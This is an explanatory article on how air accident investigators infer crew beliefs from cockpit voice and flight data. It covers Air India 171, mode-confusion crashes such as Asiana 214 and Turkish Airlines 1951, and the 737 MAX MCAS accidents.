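Investigators had no direct evidence of why the crew acted as they did. They inferred that the captain was probably flying, partly because the crew had engaged the left-hand autopilot. They could not determine whether the crew had left the engine anti-icing off by oversight or because they judged it unnecessary in the conditions. They also could not study how the two pilots worked together, or whether their experience or terms of employment played a part. Investigators inferred from what the pilots did and failed to do that the crew "presumably"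 did not identify the stall.

As a partial substitute for the cockpit voice recording, the investigators studied air traffic control recordings, as DW's *Black box 'unintelligible'* reported in August 2014. For almost three minutes the crew and a controller had tried and failed to reach each other, and another airliner offered to relay messages. At 01:44:29 the crew said that they were at 31,000 feet and avoiding weather. Thirty-seven seconds later the aircraft, already close to a stall, began to descend. The message is consistent with the pilots being distracted by the radio problem and the storm. But a crew would not normally tell a controller that their speed was falling, so their not mentioning it is very weak evidence that they had not noticed.

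When investigators presented the final report in April 2016, they asked of the crew, "Why didn't they react?", but had no answer (Daily Herald, 2016). Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems* also reported that the BEA could not exactly explain the crew's actions because the recorder was faulty.

A cockpit voice recording might have helped show whether the crew never saw the speed fall or saw it and blamed the storm. It might also have shown whether they mistook the shaking before the stall for turbulence. Without it, the investigators could still use the flight data to support recommendations for better sensor protection, a change to the autopilot's logic and training in high-altitude stalls. None of their recommendations concerned how the pilots communicated.

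They also recommended that maintenance checks on MD-80s test every CVR track, including the one from the area microphone. According to BEA guidance on poor recordings, airlines do not use the CVR in daily operations, so its importance becomes obvious only after an accident. This helps explain why such faults persist.

### Air India 171: one exchange, opposing readings

Air India 171, a Boeing 787, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. According to the flight data, both engines' fuel control switches changed from RUN to CUTOFF about one second apart, shortly after take-off. The switches returned to RUN about ten seconds later, too late for the engines to recover.

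The preliminary report summarised a short exchange from the CVR. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify the speakers, quote their exact words or give the time of the exchange.

At least four explanations fit:

| What happened | The question would be | The denial would be |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot who answered cut the fuel deliberately | Genuine alarm | False |
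| The pilot who answered moved the switches by mistake | Genuine alarm | Sincere but wrong |
| A fault changed the switch signals | A sincere but wrong accusation | True |
| The pilot who asked moved the switches himself | A pretence, or a mistake about his own action | True |

American press reports in July 2025, citing early assessments by US officials, suggested that the captain had moved the switches. Pilots' groups and the captain's father have challenged the focus on the crew. Supporters of an electrical explanation point out that an FDR records the electrical state of a switch and cannot show whether a person moved it.

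The two remarks cannot settle the dispute on their own. If the question was sincere, the speaker believed that the fuel was off and that his colleague was responsible. He could have been right that the fuel was off but wrong about his colleague.

The full recording should be more informative than the summary. The microphone channels may identify the speakers. The timing of the question could also help, because engine readings take a moment to fall. A question almost immediately after the second switch changed would suggest that the speaker had seen or heard the switches move. A later question would also fit a pilot who was reading the engine display. Two distinctive clicks on the area microphone would be evidence that the switches physically moved, but not of who moved them.

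Physical tests have since made it harder to argue that vibration or a stray touch moved both switches. Each switch has a lock, and a pilot must lift the switch before moving it. In July 2026 the Indian government reported that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The finding is less relevant to a possible electrical fault, and investigators were still examining the thrust control module.

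The AAIB had not published its final report by 18 November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026) reported that, on the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB said its preliminary report was factual and did not assign blame. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) linked the delay to GE Aerospace's continuing engine analysis, while a source quoted in Lalitha's *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready* (2026) blamed the heavy criticism of the preliminary report.

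In July the government told India's Supreme Court that the report could be ready by mid-September, or by the end of October with an extension. On 18 November it said the investigation was in its final stage and asked the court to adjourn for two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The captain's father is asking the court for an independent inquiry. Vidhi Santosh Mehta reported in *Air India AI 171 Crash* (2026) that a lawyer for another petitioner has alleged a conflict of interest because three of the five investigators came from the aviation regulator. The court has put the request for another inquiry on hold until the AAIB reports.

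### From two hours to 25

Most CVRs record in a loop, so new sound replaces the oldest. If the aircraft still has power after an incident, the recorder can overwrite the period investigators need. The NTSB tells its investigators to have someone cut power to the CVR as soon as possible, often by pulling a circuit breaker. Cookson (2025), in *Some of Our CVR Data Are Missing*, identified 92 airline accidents and incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which investigators could not retrieve the relevant recording.

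Longer recordings also preserve more evidence of what a crew was thinking earlier in the flight. On Air France 447, a 30-minute recorder would have lost the pilot's first remarks about climbing, made about 39 minutes before the crash.

Since 2021, European Union rules have required 25-hour recorders on newly manufactured airliners with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms. In the United States, the FAA's 2026 rule covers newly built aircraft, and the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gives airlines until May 2030 to fit 25-hour recorders to older airliners. Many aircraft in service can therefore still carry two-hour recorders. Longer recordings will prevent losses from overwriting, but they would not have saved the Air Algérie recording, which failed for a different reason.

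### Proposals for cockpit cameras

Investigators have wanted cockpit images as well as sound for more than 25 years. In 2000 the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit image recorders on airliners. EgyptAir 990 had crashed into the Atlantic the year before. The NTSB later attributed the dive to the relief copilot's control inputs, while Egyptian authorities interpreted the same recordings differently and argued for a mechanical failure. The NTSB held a public hearing on image recorders in 2004 and renewed its recommendation in 2015, but the FAA has not required them.

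Investigators argue that a cockpit camera captures actions that make no distinctive sound and displays that the FDR does not store. It can show who moved a switch or where a pilot pointed. After the Air India crash, Willie Walsh, head of the airline trade body IATA, said video might have helped the investigation considerably.

Pilots' unions have replied that existing recorders provide enough information and that money would be better spent on improving the flight data. They also argue that cameras invade privacy, that footage could mislead viewers and that someone would eventually leak it. Their distrust goes back to the first voice recorders. When the FAA mandated CVRs in 1964, it promised not to use them in its own enforcement cases but said it could not bind the courts. A pilot writing for Informa Markets recalled a captain who used to cover the cockpit microphone with the rubber tip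 of a crutch. US law now bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit video as well as audio, but recordings could still leak from elsewhere.

Air India 171 makes it hard to argue that existing recorders are sufficient, because even the cause of the switch changes is in dispute. The privacy objection to cameras is stronger, but it applies mainly to those that film faces. A camera aimed at the instrument panel and central controls could show a hand on a fuel switch without showing the pilot's head, but it could not show whether the pilot meant to cut the fuel or had reached for the wrong control.

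The provisions ICAO adopted in 2018 follow this narrower approach, covering screens and the operation of switches. They apply to aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms whose manufacturers applied for type certification in 2023 or later. The 787 was certified in 2011, so Air India's aircraft would not have needed such a recorder even if it had been built this year.

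## Accidents in which the recorded mode contradicted what the crew believed

Investigators have yet to explain why the fuel switches on Air India 171 changed position. In four earlier accidents, they had little doubt about what the automation had done, but had to explain why the crew acted as though it were doing something else. Every pilot in the cockpit died in three of those accidents, and the evidence for what the crews believed ranges from a suspicious coincidence of digits to answers from pilots who survived.

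### Air Inter 148: one number, two descents

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain ridge while approaching Strasbourg in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The aircraft had begun its final descent in the right place, but at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. The autopilot descends at that rate when it is in vertical speed mode with a target of 3,300 feet per minute.

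A button on the A320's autopilot panel switched the descent knob between vertical speed and flight path angle. In vertical speed mode, the window above the knob showed hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. In flight path angle mode, "-3.3" meant a descent at 3.3 degrees. The two displays differed only by the decimal point and a small label elsewhere on the panel.

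To compare the two descents, take a ground speed of 140 knots, at which an aircraft covers about 14,180 feet a minute. Its rate of descent is that speed multiplied by the tangent of the slope:

14,180 × tan 3.3° = 14,180 × 0.0577 ≈ 820 feet per minute

Working backwards from 3,300 feet per minute gives the slope that the aircraft would actually follow:

3,300 ÷ 14,180 ≈ 0.233 = tan 13.1°

The same two digits therefore produce a path about four times as steep. An aircraft on the 3.3-degree slope takes almost two and a half minutes and 5.7 nautical miles to lose 2,000 feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, it takes 36 seconds and 1.4 nautical miles.

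The crew probably believed they had commanded the gentle slope. The French commission of inquiry, which reported in 1993, reached this view largely by elimination, since both pilots were dead and had said little to each other during the approach. No pilot would choose to descend at 3,300 feet per minute at that point, and a random slip would be unlikely to produce the same digits as a sensible angle.

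The coincidence doesn't prove mode confusion, however. A pilot could have forgotten to press the button, or pressed it without effect. He could also have known he was in vertical speed mode and absent-mindedly dialled a figure from the approach briefing, which would be a slip rather than a false belief about the mode. The commission thought one of these errors fairly probable and a panel failure very unlikely, but it did not claim to be certain of the cause. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, which helps with either kind of error.

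### China Airlines 140: a mode the captain named aloud

On 26 April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600R was flying towards the runway at Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which is used to abandon a landing. The lever increases thrust and sets the flight director to go-around mode, which calls for a climb. According to the official Japanese inquiry, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he triggered it at 11:14:05 UTC, at about 1,070 feet. The captain noticed the unwanted mode almost immediately.

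The captain told the copilot that he had triggered the lever and should disengage it. He also told him to correct the flight path, which had become too high, and warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the copilot triggered the lever, both autopilots came on with that mode still active. They commanded a climb while the copilot pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

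Pushing the wheel lowered the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tail. The autopilot responded to the lack of climb by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached, nose-up. The stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in about 18 seconds, close to its limit. On this aircraft, pushing the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. The operations manual explicitly required the pilots to disconnect it themselves, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*.

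After about 30 seconds the autopilots were off, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. The captain took over at about 510 feet and pushed the wheel almost as far as it would go. Nine seconds later he called out "Go lever" and the thrust increased sharply. With the stabiliser still set for a climb, the aircraft rose steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 were killed, and the seven survivors were all passengers.

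The captain knew the name of the mode, which is unusual in mode confusion, but both pilots seem to have misunderstood its effect. The commission concluded that they did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what would happen when a pilot overrode the autopilot. The captain's warnings are good evidence that he had noticed the mode, and the copilot's continued pushing suggests that he did not realise the stabiliser was moving against his input. The captain may also have assumed for a time that the copilot had disengaged the mode as instructed.

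It is much less clear why the crew engaged the autopilots. The commission found no definite words on the CVR in which either pilot announced or explained this. The copilot may have wanted help returning to the glide path, the correct line of descent to the runway, but the flight data would look the same if he had thought engaging the autopilots would cancel the go-around.

The captain's silence about the autopilots is weak evidence that he was unaware of them. One second before they came on, the aircraft was also far enough above the glide path, and slow enough, that he should have called out both deviations as the monitoring pilot, but he called out neither. The commission found that he was issuing one instruction after another, which left the copilot little room to take the initiative.

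The intercom had put identical sound on both pilots' channels, so the commission had to infer who sat in which seat. It relied on the pilots' replies to a checklist item about shoulder harnesses ("fasten right" and "fasten left"). It also compared damage to the seats with the pilots' heights, because the taller man would have set his seat lower.

FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reported that the inquiry faulted the design of the flight control computers as well as the crew and their training. Three similar incidents had occurred on A300-600Rs and related aircraft by 1991. In 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on the accident aircraft.

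### Turkish Airlines 1951: a landing mode at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The captain was instructing, the copilot was on his 17th training flight with passengers, and a safety pilot was observing. The crew knew an instrument was faulty, but nothing in their manuals connected it with engine thrust.

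The fault was in the left radio altimeter, which measures height by timing a radio echo from the ground. It gave a reading of −8 feet. As the aircraft left 2,000 feet, the autothrottle entered "retard flare" mode, which closes the throttles just before touchdown. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) lists the conditions for this mode:

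- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a speed mode.
- The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

The false height reading met the first condition, and a normal approach met the rest. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, so it kept the aircraft on the glide path. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift.

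Both pilots' mode displays read "RETARD". The board had commissioned a separate study of the crew's behaviour from Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) pointed out that the 737 uses this word for two modes. "Retard descent" closes the throttles for a descent and is normally followed by another mode that protects the aircraft from flying too slowly. "Retard flare" has no such protection, and if a pilot pushes the thrust levers forward and lets go, the autothrottle pulls them back. About five minutes earlier, the copilot had used a descent mode that closes the throttles in the ordinary way, so the crew had a recent example of the harmless meaning.

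The crew apparently believed that the autothrottle was slowing the aircraft and would then hold the selected speed, which was 144 knots by the end. For about the first 75 seconds, the aircraft's behaviour fitted this belief. Air traffic control had brought them in above the glide path, so they needed to descend and slow down at the same time, and they would have expected idle thrust. After that, the warning sign was that the thrust did not increase. The speed fell below 144 knots at 10:25:23, and the stick shaker started 24 seconds later.

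#### How much the investigators could infer

The board's strongest evidence was that no pilot manual or training course explained that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. Earlier in the approach, during a pause in a series of unexplained landing gear warnings, the captain had said "radio altimeter". The safety pilot later remarked on the altimeter failure and the captain agreed, but nobody on the recording linked it to the thrust.

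Another remark may or may not show that the crew misunderstood the automation. They tried to engage the left autopilot as well as the right, but this disconnected the right one, leaving both off. They re-engaged the right autopilot, and the copilot said "second autopilot engaged". The board noted that pilots normally say this when two autopilots are on, while the display showed only one. Dekker thought the copilot probably meant autopilot B, the right-hand one, in which case the remark was correct.

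Neither pilot called out the change to "RETARD". Turkish Airlines' manual required such call-outs, but when the board interviewed the airline's 737 pilots, it found that some made them and others only checked the display. The crew's silence is therefore weak evidence that they missed the change, and the board wrote only that they may well not have noticed the label.

In its comments on the draft, the BEA asked the board whether a statement that the false height "was visible" meant that the crew had noticed it or only that it was in the recorder data. The board answered that it meant the height was displayed. The report mentioned anything the crew had said they saw.

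Dekker went further than the evidence in one respect. He first wrote that the crew "may have" used the right autopilot to protect the automation from the faulty altimeter, but in his final findings he treated their belief in this protection as fact. Turkish Airlines crews normally used the right autopilot whenever the copilot was flying, and it had been on since the flight left Turkey. The crew also tried to engage the left autopilot after the altimeter problem had appeared, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid the left-hand equipment. The safer conclusion is that their training gave them no reason to distrust the autothrottle.

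The board was confident that the crew could not have worked out the altimeter's effect on the thrust, but it acknowledged that it was unsure why the pilots missed the loss of speed in the last 25 seconds. All three were busy with the landing checklist, and the captain was also teaching. When he called out "500 feet", the speed, shown at the same eye level on the same screen, was well below the selected value.

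How much of Dekker's analysis was made public in 2010 later became controversial. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) summarised a New York Times investigation which found that the board had largely left out his study after comments from American parties, including Boeing and the FAA. The board's report kept some of his reasoning, describing the event as an "automation surprise" and attributing it partly to an incomplete or incorrect mental model.

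### Asiana 214: pilots who could answer questions

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), three of the 307 people aboard died. All four pilots survived, including the three in the cockpit. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, and an instructor was monitoring him.

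In the 2013 Boeing 777 accident at San Francisco, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to bring it down faster. The altitude selected on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed, and none of the three pilots noted the change, according to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*.

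HOLD mode makes sense in a long idle descent on autopilot, because the autopilot can control speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, only the pilots could control speed this way.

The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, turning off both pilots' flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. The pilot flying asked for "flight director off", but the two were never off at the same time. The NTSB found that some pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and then one back on, though on circling approaches rather than straight-in visual ones. The 777 manuals did not mention this habit.

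The target speed was 137 knots. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the pilot flying pulled back on the wheel as the aircraft sank below the glide path, and the speed kept falling. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor called "speed" and added go-around thrust, but it was too late for the aircraft to clear the seawall.

The pilot flying told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to come out of idle before the speed fell too low. The instructor said the crew had set 137 knots and he had assumed the autothrottle was maintaining it. Investigators could not have learned of these expectations from the recorders alone, because thrust levers left at idle look the same in the data whether the pilots trusted the autothrottle or had forgotten about it.

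Other evidence suggests that this expectation was easy to form. In 2010, during certification flights for the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle has similar logic, an FAA test pilot was surprised when the autothrottle did not stop a loss of speed in HOLD mode. The test pilot's reaction makes the Asiana pilots' account of their own surprise easier to believe.

Boeing and Asiana, which each had a financial interest in the outcome, disagreed in their submissions to the NTSB about what these facts showed. Boeing argued that the aircraft and its systems had worked as designed and that the crew had failed to monitor and control their speed, thrust and glide path. Asiana accepted that the crew should have monitored the speed, but argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely. The airline also said that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle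 to maintain the proper speed in HOLD mode, as GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reported.

The NTSB accepted parts of both arguments. It gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late go-around. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing. Christopher Hart, its acting chairman, said that good design also meant "minimizing surprises and uncertainties", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB*.

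### Comparing the evidence for belief

| Flight | Active mode | Crew's apparent belief | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 | Vertical speed | The aircraft would follow a 3.3-degree slope | Elimination of alternatives |
| China Airlines 140 | Go-around | Pushing the wheel would bring the aircraft back down | Speech, together with control inputs |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Retard flare | The autothrottle would hold the selected speed | Elimination, based on the manuals and the aircraft's behaviour |
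| Asiana 214 | HOLD | The autothrottle would hold the selected speed | Testimony |

The evidence for what the crew believed is strongest for Asiana, because the pilots stated the belief themselves and it fits the recorded data. At Nagoya, the captain's speech shows that he knew which mode was active, but his understanding of that mode is an inference from what the two pilots did. The Amsterdam evidence shows more clearly what the crew did not know than what they believed. Air Inter is the weakest case for mode confusion specifically, because a pilot who had the right mode in mind but made a slip would have left the same data.

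Elimination also depends on a complete list of alternatives. Dekker acknowledged this limit when he wrote that the data in a human factors inquiry always "underdetermine" the explanation, meaning that more than one account will fit. He preferred accounts that explain more of the data in more detail.

#### What survivors can remember

An interview can reveal what a pilot expected to happen next, which no recorder stores. An investigator can also ask how the pilot understands a system in general, and the answer depends less on his memory of the accident. If a pilot misdescribes HOLD mode when asked how the autothrottle works, that is evidence of a faulty mental model, regardless of what he remembers of the approach.

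Memory of the approach itself is less reliable, even in an honest witness. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who were asked with the word "smashed" gave an average of about 41 miles per hour, and those who were asked with "contacted" gave about 32. An investigator who asks a pilot "When did you realise the autothrottle had stopped working?" may similarly suggest that the autothrottle had failed and that the pilot noticed at a particular moment.

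Pilots also learn how the accident happened before they finish giving their accounts of it. Once a pilot knows that the autothrottle was in HOLD, he has difficulty recalling what he thought before he knew. He may say that he "assumed" it was controlling the speed when he had not thought about it at all. The instructor's statement on Asiana 214 has this weakness, because it could describe either a definite expectation or just the absence of any doubt.

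A surviving pilot may also have a licence, a job and a reputation to protect, and misunderstanding complicated automation sounds better than not paying attention. This doesn't make the Asiana accounts false. Investigators can ask pilots to describe events in their own words before showing them any data, interview them separately, and compare their accounts with the recordings. They can give more weight to details that are awkward for the witness or that someone else can check. It is at least somewhat awkward for a captain to admit, as the Asiana pilot did, that he misunderstood his own aircraft's autothrottle.

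Hindsight affects interviewers as much as it affects readers of the flight data. Dekker wrote that the real puzzle is what was important to the crew at the time, and why, so an interviewer would do better to ask a pilot what he was looking at than why he ignored the speed.

### Is mode confusion just a failure to monitor speed?

One objection is that the crew's confusion about the mode matters little, because the airspeed was displayed and they failed to monitor it. The American team in the Turkish Airlines investigation, made up of the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing, took this position in its comments on the draft report. It argued that the crew had clear and timely indications of the problem and could have pushed the throttles forward. It described the necessary response as normal airmanship, "since airspeed monitoring is required for normal flight".

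Explaining an accident by what the crew believed risks circular reasoning. An investigator might say that the pilots did not watch the speed because they trusted the autothrottle, and then cite that failure as proof of their trust. Dekker himself, writing with Erik Hollnagel in 2004, criticised terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" for replacing one label with another. An explanation based on mode confusion needs evidence of the crew's belief other than the failure it is meant to explain.

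Asiana 214 meets that standard, since the pilots described what they expected and the manuals and training help explain why they expected it. The objection hardly applies to Nagoya, where the main problem was that the copilot was pushing against an autopilot that was trimming the other way. Closer attention to the airspeed would not have told him why the aircraft resisted him.

A wrong belief also changes what a pilot has reason to look at. Someone who thinks the automation is holding the speed can reasonably spend more time on a checklist than someone who knows that it is not. Suppose the Asiana pilots had known that the autothrottle was in HOLD. They would have had a specific task to perform at 137 knots, namely to add thrust, and would not have had to rely on a routine glance to catch the problem. (Experiments in simulators, discussed later, have tested how often pilots notice mode changes.)

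After the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board learned of four other 737 flights on which the autothrottle had entered retard flare too early. All four landed safely after the crews disconnected it. These aircraft were already stable on the glide path, where idle thrust would have looked wrong, whereas on Turkish Airlines 1951 it looked right for more than a minute. This rough comparison supports the view that expectations affected what crews noticed, although those who flew after the crash may have been more alert because of Boeing's notice to airlines.

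The crew's mistaken belief about the autothrottle only partly explains the Turkish Airlines accident. For 24 seconds before the stick shaker activated, the speed was below the value the crew had selected, and for the last nine of those seconds the box around the speed reading was amber and flashing. The belief explains why the three pilots did not expect the low speed. To explain why they all missed it, the board also cited the late checklist, the captain's teaching duties and the design of the speed display. Its conclusions included the failure to monitor speed and pitch.

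The distinction affects the choice of remedy. An audible low-speed warning, which the board asked Boeing and the regulators to assess, could help any crew that had stopped watching the speed for any reason. Changing the autothrottle so that one faulty altimeter could not close the throttles would remove the hazard itself. Boeing had considered the problem in 2004, after retard flare activated on two flights at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene in time.

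## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents: one record, competing explanations

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the 737 MAX, could move the tail to push the nose down without a pilot command. When Boeing assessed MCAS, it counted on pilots to intervene in time, as it had with retard flare. False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people aboard. The flight data leave little doubt about what MCAS did, but investigators from Ethiopia, the United States and France disagreed about how far the Ethiopian Airlines crew's actions contributed to the second crash.

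### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During development Boeing found that they tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high, and it added MCAS to counter this. The original version worked as follows, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019:

1. MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up.
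2. It compared the measured angle of attack with a threshold that depended on the Mach number.
3. If the angle was above the threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. One such movement lasted up to about ten seconds.
4. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

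Pilots trim an aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. When the column becomes heavy, a pilot will normally trim until the force disappears. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, trimming gave only brief relief, because it also started the five-second countdown to the next activation.

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, two flight control computers alternated, each using the sensor on its own side. On both accident flights, MCAS was using the left sensor, which was faulty.

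MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). In nine seconds, it therefore moved the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees. Pilots read the stabiliser's position in units of roughly one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

In the Ethiopian data, the pilots' trim switches appear to have moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. The stabiliser was at 2.3 units before the second MCAS activation, which lasted about seven seconds and would have removed about 1.9 units. The captain had to trim for nine seconds to return it to 2.3 units, a rate of about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, undoing one full activation would take about 12 seconds.

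### Three crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in service for less than three months. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and the check after installation failed to catch the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, wrote in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the engineer had not recorded the check's readings. The engineer offered photographs as evidence, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and others were of a different aircraft.

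#### Lion Air 043

The aircraft flew to Jakarta that night as Lion Air 043. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight, and the speed and altitude on the captain's side disagreed with the copilot's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up after this and several more activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

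The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

#### Lion Air 610

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The stick shaker started again, and within ten seconds the copilot called out that the airspeeds disagreed. A minute after take-off the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps pilots learn by heart. The flaps were fully up at 23:22:33 UTC, and the stabiliser moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. The captain asked for flaps again, and extending them disabled MCAS for more than two minutes, whether or not he saw the connection. The flaps later went back up, and the CVR recorded no discussion of the change.

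MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain trimmed against it each time, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept the stabiliser mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile the copilot was looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then reading it aloud. At 23:30:48 the captain asked him to take over the controls. The copilot also trimmed nose-up, but too briefly:

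| MCAS started | MCAS ran for | Stabiliser afterwards | Copilot's pull on the column | Copilot then trimmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | Not given | 1 s |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb | 1 s, then 4 s |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb | 2 s |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb | 2 s |

The copilot twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered "it's ok". The flight data ended at 23:31:54. In the KNKT's account of the handover, the captain does not tell the copilot how much trimming the aircraft needed. He may not have realised how much he had been trimming.

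#### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian 302 left Addis Ababa at 05:38 UTC on 10 March 2019. Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker started. The captain, who was flying, tried twice to engage the autopilot, then asked in Amharic what was going on. He engaged it on the third attempt, but it disconnected after 32 seconds.

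The flaps finished retracting at 05:40:00, and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain pulled on the column with about 90 pounds of force but used the trim switches for only two seconds. During the second MCAS activation, he trimmed for nine seconds. The copilot then asked, "Stab trim cut-out?", and the captain told him to do it.

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, with the aircraft badly out of trim. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the speed passed the 737's limit of 340 knots. The pilots had to pull with 80 to 110 pounds of force to keep the nose up. At 05:41:47 the copilot offered to trim by hand, and seven seconds later he said it was not working.

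About half a minute before impact, the FDR recorded two very short nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches. The pilots must therefore have reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the nose dropped. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots.

#### What flight 043 shows

The crew of Lion Air 043 survived the fault by using the cutout switches early enough, but that doesn't show that they knew what was wrong. Like the other crews, they let MCAS activate several times, and the captain reconnected the motor, which he would hardly have done if he had understood the cause. They also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, which the other crews lacked.

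The comparison is even less informative about Ethiopian 302, whose crew did use the cutout switches, 38 seconds after the first activation began. By then the stabiliser was far from its normal setting and the aircraft was accelerating. A crew could use the switches, which had saved flight 043, and still lose control if they had not first trimmed the nose up and reduced thrust.

### A system the crews could not name

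Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, a decision that later became part of a criminal case against the company. MCAS was largely unknown to pilots until the first accident, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move existing 737 pilots to the MAX with "Level B" training, which requires no simulator session. The US House Transportation Committee examined this objective in its final report in September 2020.

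The Lion Air crews therefore had no name for what the aircraft was doing, which affects how much investigators can learn from what they said. On flight 610 the copilot told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem". In the KNKT's account, neither pilot mentions the trim, although the captain was using his trim switches every few seconds. The copilot did name the airspeed and altitude disagreements, which appeared as written messages on his screen. The crew then spent several minutes on a checklist for the airspeed problem while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

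After landing, the captain of flight 043 had similarly logged only faults that the aircraft had labelled for him. He reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that makes the controls feel heavier at speed. He did not mention the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned an electrical connector, flushed the air pressure lines and released the aircraft.

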